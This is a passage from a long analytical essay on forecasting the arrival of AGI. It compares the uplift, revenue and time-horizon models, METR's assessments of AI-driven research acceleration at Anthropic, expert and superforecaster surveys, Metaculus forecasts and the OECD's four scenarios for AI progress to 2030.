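| Doubling every 3.6 months, close to the trend in Anthropic's staff surveys | November 2027 |
| Uplift already 4, as Anthropic's staff reported in April | September 2027 |
| Uplift only 1.2, the top of METR's results for developers | May 2029 |
| Uplift only 1.04, the bottom of those results | April 2030 |
| Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

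Uncertainty about the threshold now shifts the forecast by only a few months, a clear improvement on the old method. But the forecast now depends on present uplift, which is hard to measure, and plausible values put the arrival of the Automated Coder anywhere from 2027 to 2030.

The AI Futures Project found that the leading company's annualised revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It extends that relationship to a guess at how much revenue a company would have when it reached the Automated Coder. Companies count their revenue carefully, but it is a loose measure of what AI can do because it also depends on prices, marketing and how a company divides its compute between customers and research.

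Industry-wide totals can also be misleading. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8 times in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic ten times, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share rose, even if neither company's own growth did.

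Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods (time horizon, uplift and revenue) gave nearly the same date. The agreement would be more convincing if different people had chosen the inputs. The authors say they tried not to look at the results while choosing, but admit they may have unconsciously favored inputs that confirmed their existing views. Lifland had also already seen the results of the simple uplift model. Brendan Halstead, the third author, got a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from the model, but found this overconfident and lowered it to 60%.

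The August version also requires a company to train a new model before better algorithms can take effect, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. The authors made clear for the first time that all their dates assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so the forecast would not be proven wrong if a government slowed AI down and delayed the milestones.

### Trials and surveys

The uplift forecast depends most on how much AI helps researchers now. The best early evidence counted against AI speeding up AI research. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, METR gave 16 developers a total of 246 tasks on software projects they knew well and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but thought it had made them about 20% faster.

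That result comes from tools that are now nearly two years old. METR tried to repeat the trial with newer ones, and the raw results suggested speed-ups of 4% to 20%. But METR (2026) explained in February that many developers had refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and they are probably those AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once. It concluded that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much more.

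Randomised trials may be becoming impractical, since few developers will now agree to work without AI. Surveys are easier to run but less trustworthy. METR (2026) acknowledges about its own survey of technical workers that people find it hard to answer complex quantitative questions accurately, and the 2025 trial showed that they can even be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence, because of the sample size, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them.

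The AI Futures Project nevertheless draws on Anthropic's surveys, in which the reported coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. It argues that a constant bias in the responses would distort the level of uplift more than the trend. That is reasonable, but enthusiasm for a new model could easily have increased the bias over those months.

Counting output avoids relying on people's impressions. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa, a METR researcher whose colleagues partly disagree, put this figure into standard economic models and calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output (Kwa 2026). The calculation assumes that each line of code is as valuable as before and that code has not become wordier. This assumption could be badly wrong, because AI can easily write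 long code.

### Anthropic and Google

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether AI itself is improving faster. A METR team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a speedup near 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

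The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. One explanation METR considers is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the rise since then. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do.

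*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace of progress was otherwise unchanged. The internal models released to staff since then make that argument hard to defend.

METR thinks that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. Most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate is redacted, so outsiders largely have to trust it.

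Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, calculated how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the overall pace of progress. Progress comes from both better algorithms and larger training runs. If algorithms normally account for between half and two-thirds of it, and compute grows as before, algorithms must now be improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times because AI may not be responsible for the whole speed-up. In the equation, the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of research labour, so labour must have grown 4 to 9 times. Ideas have also become harder to find during the year of faster progress, so Cotra estimates about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

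This chain of reasoning magnifies any error in the starting figure. If the pace has risen by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2, the same steps give a labour increase of only about 3 times, before any allowance for harder ideas. In Kokotajlo's formula, the Automated Coder would arrive in about April 2027 if the uplift were 10 in November 2026, and in about March 2028 if it were 3. The comparison is rough because research labour includes more than coding, but it shows that different readings of a single index can shift the forecast by about a year.

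Even the lower figure is more than many people expected. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, sooner than most outside researchers had projected. Whether it compounds depends on β, and one year of faster progress is little evidence of whether it will. A large one-time jump in AI's usefulness to researchers in late 2025 would also have raised the pace for a while. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration in the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

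Anthropic had been more cautious in its public reports than in its private ones. The public version of its August risk report said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. In a securities filing in early November, as Cotra notes, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed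 from current ones.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company. AI had automated some components of research, but people remained involved. *Decrypt* reported that AI wrote most of Google's production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment.

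The next month, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. *The News International* reported the interview on 29 November. His remark and the October report can both be true. As ideas get harder to find, a company needs more research labour each year to keep the same pace. If AI now supplies the extra labour that Google once had to hire, it can be a major factor in the lab's progress without speeding it up.

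Google may also have fallen behind Anthropic in using AI for research, or the two companies' separate indexes may measure different things. No outside team has published a comparable assessment of Google. Sarma and colleagues consider the automation of AI research the most relevant early sign of rapid gains and want the companies to measure it in a standard way. They suggest that governments reconsider any plan that assumes a long timeline if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

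## Asking experts, superforecasters and markets

Models of AI research depend on numbers that nobody has measured well, so their builders fill the gaps with judgement. Surveys and forecasting platforms ask people directly when they expect AGI. The respondents include AI researchers, superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public who sign up.

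### How the largest survey arrived at 2047

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues contacted researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year. About 15% of them, or 2,778 people, took part. The team paid participants and revealed little about the topic beforehand, so that people with strong views on AI's future would not be especially likely to answer.

Half of the respondents received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and named a year for each. The other half received three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave a probability for each. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. Their headline date is the year in which the average curve passes 50%. If one respondent gives a 90% chance by 2047 and another gives 10%, the average is 50%, although neither thinks the chance is even. The fitted curves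 are gamma distributions, which eventually rise to 100%, so they can't represent a chance that the milestone is never reached.

One question was when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The other, on "full automation of labor", was when every occupation would be automatable, meaning that machines could do the whole job without human help, and do it better and more cheaply than people.

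| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents in 2023 | 1,714 | 774 |
| 10% chance, 2023 survey | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance, 2023 survey | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50% chance, 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |
| 50% chance, 2016 survey | 2061 | 2136 |

Survey respondents also considered the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. The median respondent gave about an even chance that the argument for an "intelligence explosion" was broadly correct, but only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people two years after it could do every task. Grace and colleagues received the same two answers in 2016.

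### Sixty-nine years between two wordings

Occupations consist of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, but it was more than 60 years later in all three surveys. Both questions included the same instruction to ignore adoption, though some respondents may have overlooked it in the occupations question. Sarma and colleagues nonetheless describe that question as being about economic deployment as well as capability.

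Part of the gap comes from the shape of the curves. The average curve for tasks climbs from 10% to 50% in 20 years, while the one for occupations takes 79 years. A fall of ten percentage points in the average probability therefore delays the date by about 20 years for occupations, compared with five for tasks. But the forecasts also differ for the same year. A straight line between the two known points on the occupations curve puts the chance of automating every occupation by 2047 at about 15%, compared with 50% for every task.

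Only the tasks question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That difference is probably too small to explain the gap. Even if a disruption made full automation impossible, respondents would have to think a disruption about 70% likely by 2047 to bring the 50% for tasks down to 15% for occupations. If the true figure for occupations were 25%, they would still have to think a disruption 50% likely.

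The order of the questions seems a better explanation. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. They most often named computer and mathematical work, which includes their own. Thinking about an occupation that is hard to automate may have made them more cautious. Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but a survey that varied the order of the questions could test this explanation.

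Asking for a year instead of a probability also changes the answer. Respondents who named years for fixed probabilities gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do every task within 17 years, by 2040, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put that point 34 years away, in 2057. Perhaps mentioning 50 years makes distant dates seem reasonable, while asking when the probability will reach 90% pushes people to commit to a year. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally.

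They also estimated the remaining time indirectly, by asking how far each respondent's own area of AI had come towards human level during that person's time in it and projecting the same pace forward. The median projection was 19 more years. The survey's 2047 forecast is therefore compatible with anything from about 2040 to 2057, even without considering the question about occupations.

### A panel with superforecasters on it

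The Forecasting Research Institute runs a newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people repeatedly. Its members include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and superforecasters. A sample of the public also answers. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

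For this wave, AGI meant a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every primarily non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote in the same write-up gives a different, apparently stricter definition, in which AI exceeds top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work.

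Panellists estimated the chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They also gave the year in which they expected this agreement, assuming it happens. The median expert gave an 80% chance and a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, again assuming it happens. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The reported date of 2050 is therefore conditional. If the 80% and the conditional dates came from one person, that person would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050 and reach 50% around 2057. The chance by 2039 would be 20%, so the chance by 2030 would be small. The panel's standard is lower than that of Grace and colleagues in two respects, since it excludes physical work and allows the machine to cost more than a person, but its date is later. The two groups have different members, and panellists may also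 expect their colleagues to be slow to agree that AGI has arrived.

Experts and superforecasters disagreed more about software. Respondents forecast when an AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, as METR measures them. The median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. When the survey opened, the longest 80% time horizon, the task length at which an AI succeeds 80% of the time, was 1.5 hours. It would reach eight hours in about March 2027 at METR's doubling time of 131 days, or in about September 2027 at the older doubling time of seven months.

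The experts' answers are hard to reconcile with one another. Their median forecast for the time horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, which implies a doubling about every seven months, in line with the older trend. Reaching eight hours from there takes one and a quarter more doublings, but they allowed at least three years for it. Some may have expected METR to run out of long tasks. Others may not have worked out what a steady doubling implies, a mistake superforecasters seem to have made less. METR measured a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed.

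The panel also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which electricity scores 8, agriculture 9 and the rise of humans 10. On average, experts gave AI a 35% chance of scoring 9 or above, which is higher than the roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039 calculated above. The comparison mixes means with medians, but it suggests that some experts expect AI to matter as much as agriculture without meeting the panel's definition of AGI. Among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the average expected score rose by 0.20 for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters.

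### What has to happen on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts, and it scores them on accuracy. In August 2020, Matthew Barnett posted the question that journalists now cite most often for AGI, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* To resolve the question, a single system must reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges trying to expose the machine can send it text, images and audio. It must also assemble a complicated model kit through a robot and do well on tests of knowledge and programming. Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, runs a small market on the same criteria.

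Sarma and colleagues think these criteria set a lower bar than most definitions of AGI, because a platform has to choose criteria it can verify. They are right about paid work, which the criteria barely test. But a system that could do every desk job and could not handle small parts would count as AGI under LEAP's definition but not under Metaculus's. The Metaculus question could also stay open after a capable system exists if nobody runs the tests.

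| Reading | Median | 25% to 75% range |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2070 | |
| Early 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 |
| October 2025 | October 2033 | |
| Between July and October 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |
| After 10 November 2026 | April 2030 | |

The latest median forecast on Metaculus, 15 April 2030, is within two weeks of the early 2025 median, although it moved three and a half years later and back again in between. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes the same swing among experts, many of whom became sceptical of short timelines during 2025 and then, in early 2026, suddenly began to predict an imminent intelligence explosion. Manifold's market has shown an expected year of 2036, but that is a mean, which a few very late dates can pull up.

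Metaculus also has a question with easier criteria, about a "weakly general" system. In the second half of 2026, its median forecast was September 2027. Forecasters on a third question expected superintelligence about 28 months after that weaker system. That implies January 2030, about ten months before the date the site then gave for general AI. Nobody has to make the site's forecasts consistent with each other, and these appear not to be, though adding medians is only a rough calculation and far fewer people answered the third question.

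Scoring rewards accuracy only when a question resolves. Metaculus has a strong record on short-term questions that have resolved, but this one is not due to close until 24 December 2199. Sarma and colleagues point out that real-money markets have a related problem. Bettors must tie up capital for years, so few take part, and someone with a stake in an AI company could move the price cheaply.

### Scaling, and two forecasts from November

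In a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76% of researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about the method instead of the date, so a researcher could agree with the 76% and still expect the missing ideas within five years, though people often cite the figure against short timelines. What counts as a current approach has also changed since the survey, when models trained to reason through reinforcement learning were only a few months old.

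Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, had long argued that models' inability to learn on the job limits their usefulness. Early in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), published on 13 November, forecasts AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

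Patel's main reason is AI's progress in mathematics. In 2024, models could barely solve high-school competition problems, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open new fields. Patel replies that AI solved the prize problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it less than mathematics does, because mathematicians want understanding while AI companies mostly want whatever makes training work better. Patiently trying many combinations of known ideas might therefore produce a lot of progress in AI research.

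The essay also cites figures from the companies. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. In one summer, the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day to over $7,000. The OpenAI figure measures spending and is little evidence of what the company got for it. The comparison with mathematics is also weak, because a computer can check a proof with little computation, while finding out whether a training method works at full scale can take an expensive run. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work, so the forecast depends on AI research being automated first.

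Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects full automation much later, with a median of 2040. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on 27 November, he gave about a 20% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo, who argued the other side, gave it more than 50%.

Erdil doubts that there will be a "software-only singularity", a takeoff on a fixed stock of chips and data. To produce a decade of progress in months, the loop would have to continue through many orders of magnitude of improvement before fading, and Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to expect that. In the equation from the previous section, this is a doubt about β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Erdil still expects AI to keep improving, and predicts that by next year it will beat any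 video game sold on Steam and fold laundry through a robot at roughly human speed.

Patel's case is good evidence that AI will soon do much more of AI research. It is weaker evidence about how far the resulting feedback loop will go, and a forecast of AGI by 2030 depends on both. A 20% chance within about two years is also substantial. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that their probabilities did not differ hugely and that society needs a plan either way.

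### Who answers, and what they know

Early surveys drew heavily on enthusiasts. Müller and Bostrom's 2012–2013 survey had 170 respondents, of whom 72 came from a conference on AGI and only 29 were among the most cited people in AI. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) notes that the AGI group was the most willing to reply. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee surveyed people at three conferences and found that the choice of conference affected every forecast. People at the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates and were more certain of them.

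Grace and colleagues found no sign of a large bias of this kind in their sample, and only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when AI would surpass people. That makes the sample more representative of the field, but it also means that most answers came from people who had not studied the question. Forecasts also varied with background, and respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to do every task 11 years earlier than the rest did.

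AI experts are not necessarily expert forecasters. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of old predictions in which people tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were asked. The 2023 survey's date and LEAP's conditional date from 2026 were both 24 years away at the time. In 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues' respondents put the automation of 90% of human tasks 25 years away. But the 2016 and 2022 surveys gave 45 and 38 years, and Metaculus now gives less than four. The pattern is still a reason to suspect that "about 25 years" partly means "not soon, but within my lifetime".

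More information does not reliably make people agree. Sarma and colleagues report that people in the same field with similar training and the same data often reach very different conclusions, and that superforecasters and specialists in one long tournament still disagreed substantially about AI's risks after months of structured discussion. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Less than a year before OpenAI's model solved a Millennium Prize problem, a quarter of the experts put the chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

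People who agree on the facts can still disagree about what they imply. Erdil and Kokotajlo, for example, can both accept that AI is speeding up research but differ about when that will stop, because no earlier case is similar enough to settle the question. Weather forecasters can correct themselves because they find out the next day whether they were right, but nobody has yet had that kind of feedback on an AGI forecast.

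Surveys, forecasting platforms and models have all moved towards earlier dates, but this agreement can mislead because the methods are less independent than Sarma and colleagues claim. They argue that agreement between independent methods strengthens the case for earlier dates. But the Metaculus page lists among its key factors the AI Futures Project's update of 10 November, which predicts an intelligence explosion in 2027. When the Metaculus median moves earlier after such a post, some of the movement may be the model's forecast counted a second time.

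## The OECD's four paths to 2030

Experts' median dates for AGI differ by decades, which makes them hard for a government to plan around. In a February 2026 working paper for the OECD, Hobbs and colleagues instead described four paths AI could follow between 2025 and 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues at its recent pace or accelerates. They judged all four plausible and gave none a probability.

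### Nine interviews and a review of the evidence

The OECD built the paths by reviewing the research literature, interviewing experts, extending measured trends and using planning techniques from strategic foresight. These techniques included horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of change, and driver mapping, which sets out the forces behind a development. The OECD used the trends in a supporting role, to make the paths concrete and consistent. The evidence runs up to October 2025.

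The OECD paper draws on interviews with nine people. Seven are academics in computing or robotics, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yoshua Bengio of Montreal. The other two are the head of a British university and a team leader at Britain's AI Security Institute. None works for a company that builds leading models. The questions covered what the best systems would reliably do in 2030, what they would still fail at, how much human help they would need, and when, if ever, AI would outperform people at most things with little human input. A larger OECD expert group then reviewed the drafts.

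The interviewees expected fast progress in mathematics, programming and work with digital tools, and slower progress in robotics, creativity and long-term planning. The abilities they described for 2030 fell between the slowing path and the continuing one. Some thought human-level or even superhuman AI was plausible by then, while others doubted that AI would reach human level within decades.

It was reasonable to leave out percentages, because nine hand-picked experts are not a sound basis for estimating them. Without them, though, readers may assume that the four paths are equally likely, which the experts did not believe.

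The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, adopted the same four paths. This is not an independent endorsement, because members of the report's writing team contributed to the OECD paper, and Bengio, who chairs the report, was one of the nine interviewees.

### What AI does alone and what it needs people for

On the stalling path, the AI of 2030 closely resembles the AI of 2025, although companies have built it into many more products. It completes short, clearly described tasks and answers questions from a huge store of knowledge, but it still hallucinates. People have to write detailed instructions, supply the context and check the results. The historical analogue is passenger aircraft, whose speed rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots because drag increases sharply near the speed of sound.

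If progress slows, AI becomes what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a useful assistant. It can work on a website for a while or deal with a company on someone's behalf, and it reasons like a researcher on well-structured problems in mathematics and science. People still define each task and review important decisions. AI has trouble learning new skills after its release, and robots mostly stay in laboratories and warehouses. Hobbs and colleagues compare the slowdown to antibiotic discovery, in which researchers found many drugs between the 1940s and the 1960s, then far fewer once their methods had found the easy ones.

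On the continuing path, AI is an expert collaborator. People set its goal and limits, and it carries out entirely digital professional projects that might take a person a month. It learns on the job to some extent, through databases of key facts and frequent retraining. Robots do some complex work outside factories. The analogue for this path is Moore's law, the doubling of computer chips' power about every two years for five decades.

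On the accelerating path, AI becomes the equivalent of a human remote worker. It pursues broad strategic goals, revises them when circumstances change and does almost every professional task that people do on a computer. It learns continually and needs people for very little of its cognitive work. Robots still do worse than people at most physical jobs unless they were developed for that particular job. The analogue for this path is DNA sequencing, whose cost fell faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020.

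The comparison with DNA sequencing fits only partly. Sequencing became cheaper so quickly because scientists invented new methods, not because sequencing machines designed their successors. One of the main reasons to expect AI progress to accelerate is that AI contributes to AI research.

The paths also have hypothetical scores on the OECD's nine scales, where 5 is roughly human level.

| Indicator | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
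|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The first column, for the stalling path, repeats the ratings that the OECD finalised in November 2024. Hobbs and colleagues present the other columns as changes "from 2025", but AI improved a great deal in the eleven months between those ratings and the cut-off for their evidence. The OECD acknowledged that the ratings needed updating for the systems of 2025. The scores in the first column are therefore probably too low for a world in which progress stops after 2025.

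### The disputes behind the paths

The main argument for a stall is that larger models may no longer bring large gains. OpenAI marketed GPT-4.5 as its largest model and charged developers $150 per million tokens (words or parts of words) of output, compared with $10 for GPT-4o. Yet users of LMArena, a site where people vote on which of two answers they prefer, did not favour it over an updated GPT-4o. GPT-5 did no better with these users.

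Benchmark scores, unlike the user votes, suggest continued progress. GPT-5 scored 99.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems on which GPT-4o scored 42%. The votes are weak evidence of a plateau in ability, because few users ask for competition mathematics and many disliked GPT-5's reserved tone. The effect of scale is also hard to judge from GPT-5, because OpenAI has not revealed how much compute it used.

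For progress to stall, larger models would have to bring disappointing returns, and either new algorithms would have to stop helping or investment would have to collapse. Hobbs and colleagues concede that some useful innovation before 2030 is likely and that even weak scaling would bring some improvement. By their arguments, a slowdown is more likely than a stall.

The case for a slowdown is largely about money. Each new generation of OpenAI's models has used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, and the cost of the compute for leading models grew by a factor of 2.8 a year from 2015 to 2024. Investors will keep paying only if they expect a return. The growing amount of AI-generated text on the web could also make training data worse. However, analysts projected that the five American companies with the largest capital budgets would spend $736 billion in 2025 and 2026. This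 spending shows that the companies expect AI to be profitable, but some of the data centres it funds will serve existing customers instead of training better models.

For progress to continue at its recent pace, researchers probably need to keep finding better algorithms. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, accounted for only a little over a tenth of that gain, so the gain came from many ideas. But by the same estimates, larger models and more data produced 60% to 95% of the overall improvement in performance. If compute stopped growing, better algorithms alone might not sustain that pace, particularly since some of them help mainly in very large models.

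The continuing path also assumes that training in reasoning carries over to work where nobody can easily check the answer. If it carries over poorly, AI could keep improving at mathematics and programming while remaining unreliable at most office work. AI systems that learn after release and notice their own mistakes may need methods nobody has invented yet.

Acceleration depends mainly on how much AI can speed up its own development. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose many algorithms, then tests them automatically and develops the best ones further. It improved several algorithms that AI systems use. In trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, developers with AI assistants completed 26% more tasks, but in METR's trial AI slowed experienced developers down. Even very fast programmers would have to wait for experiments to run.

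The closest available estimate of this path's probability comes from a pilot study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Participants estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% on the assumption that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. These estimates predate METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which makes acceleration look more likely than it did when the OECD paper came out.

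### Eight variants, including AGI and superintelligence

The four main paths assume that AI's various abilities keep improving at roughly the same relative rates as now. Each path has two variants that drop this assumption.

If progress stalls overall, AI could still become much better at narrow problems such as theorem proving, or learn to monitor its own work well enough to do simple tasks on a computer. If progress slows, robots might learn to cope with clutter and bad weather, or AI might remain poor at live conversation with several people. If progress continues, AI might still be unable to retain what it learns after training, which is close to Patel's long-standing objection to short timelines. Or robotics and vision might fall so far behind that AI is useful only for digital work.

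The accelerating path has two variants, AGI and superintelligence. The AGI variant adds human-level robotics to the main accelerating path, so AI scores 5 on all nine scales. Hobbs and colleagues think robotics could reach this level if developers apply the methods that produced general-purpose AI more extensively to physical tasks. This definition of AGI is stricter than the usual one, which the main accelerating path already meets because AI there matches or surpasses people at cognitive work.

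In the superintelligence variant, AI exceeds human level on the seven other scales and equals it on the two physical ones. It could do the same intellectual work as people faster, more accurately or on a far larger scale, and could also do intellectual work that no person can. The OECD sees three possible causes, which could act together: further breakthroughs by human researchers, growing help from AI in software engineering, and still more compute and data. AI would probably also have to use compute and data much more efficiently. Scores above human level are given only as "more than 5". The scales end at human level, so they don't measure how far beyond it such a system would be.

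Other variants are also possible. For example, AI could keep advancing at its recent pace until 2027 and then level off, combining the continuing path with a late stall.

### From two hours to 24 days

Hobbs and colleagues also estimate the 50% time horizon that AI would reach on each path by mid-2030. For software they begin with GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes and METR's original doubling time of seven months. From October 2025, when their evidence ends, to June 2030 is 56 months. After n doublings the horizon is:

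horizon = 137 minutes × 2^n

If each doubling takes r times as long as the one before, n doublings take:

months = 7 × (r^n − 1) / (r − 1)

On the slowing path, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, so r is 1.3. On the accelerating path, r is 0.9, so each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On the continuing path, r is 1 and every doubling takes seven months, so the horizon doubles eight times in 56 months. On the stalling path, the horizon doubles once and then stops growing.

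| Path | Doublings by June 2030 | Horizon | Equivalent in full-time work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 1 | 4.6 hours | Just over half a day |
| Slows | 4.7 | 2.4 days | A week and a half |
| Continues | 8 | 24 days | 15 weeks |
| Accelerates | 15.3 | 10 years | 45 years |

These results match the published figures of 4 hours, 2 days, 24 days and "more than 1 month". Claude Opus 4.6 passed the stalling path's limit in the month the OECD published the paper.

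The last two columns of the table differ because the days in the OECD paper have 24 hours, whereas METR counts only the time a person spends working on a task. Twenty-four of the OECD paper's days are about 585 hours, or 15 weeks of full-time work. Its "month" is 43,830 minutes, or 18 working weeks. METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), uses a month of 167 working hours. One reason it gives for choosing a month is that new employees start to become productive after about that long, so an AI with such a horizon might be able to learn a job as they do.

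The continuing path reaches a working month of 167 hours in about May 2029, in line with METR's central estimate of mid-2029, but does not reach a calendar month of 43,830 minutes until August 2030. The path's description has AI doing tasks that take a person a month, which is much more modest than the three and a half working months that the underlying extrapolation gives.

The paper's text also gives the wrong starting horizon for GPT-5, 217 minutes, while its table gives 137. METR reports 2 hours and 17 minutes, which is 137 minutes, so the error probably came from writing 2:17 without the colon. It did not affect the results. With a start of 217 minutes, the continuing path would have reached 39 days, well over the month given in the paper.

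All these horizons are for a 50% success rate. At 80%, GPT-5's horizon was only 26 minutes, and eight doublings bring that to 111 hours, or just under three working weeks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* extends the 80% trend and concludes that AI could do software projects lasting several days by 2030. This estimate is lower than 24 days because it uses a stricter standard of success, but the rate of growth is the same.

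### Mathematics, mouse clicks and driving

Hobbs and colleagues repeated the exercise for six other fields, using data from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Five of these fields are below. The months and days again count all 24 hours of each day.

| Field | Horizon in 2025 | Doubling time | 2030 if progress slows | 2030 if it continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 119 minutes | 2.9 months | 17 days | Over a month |
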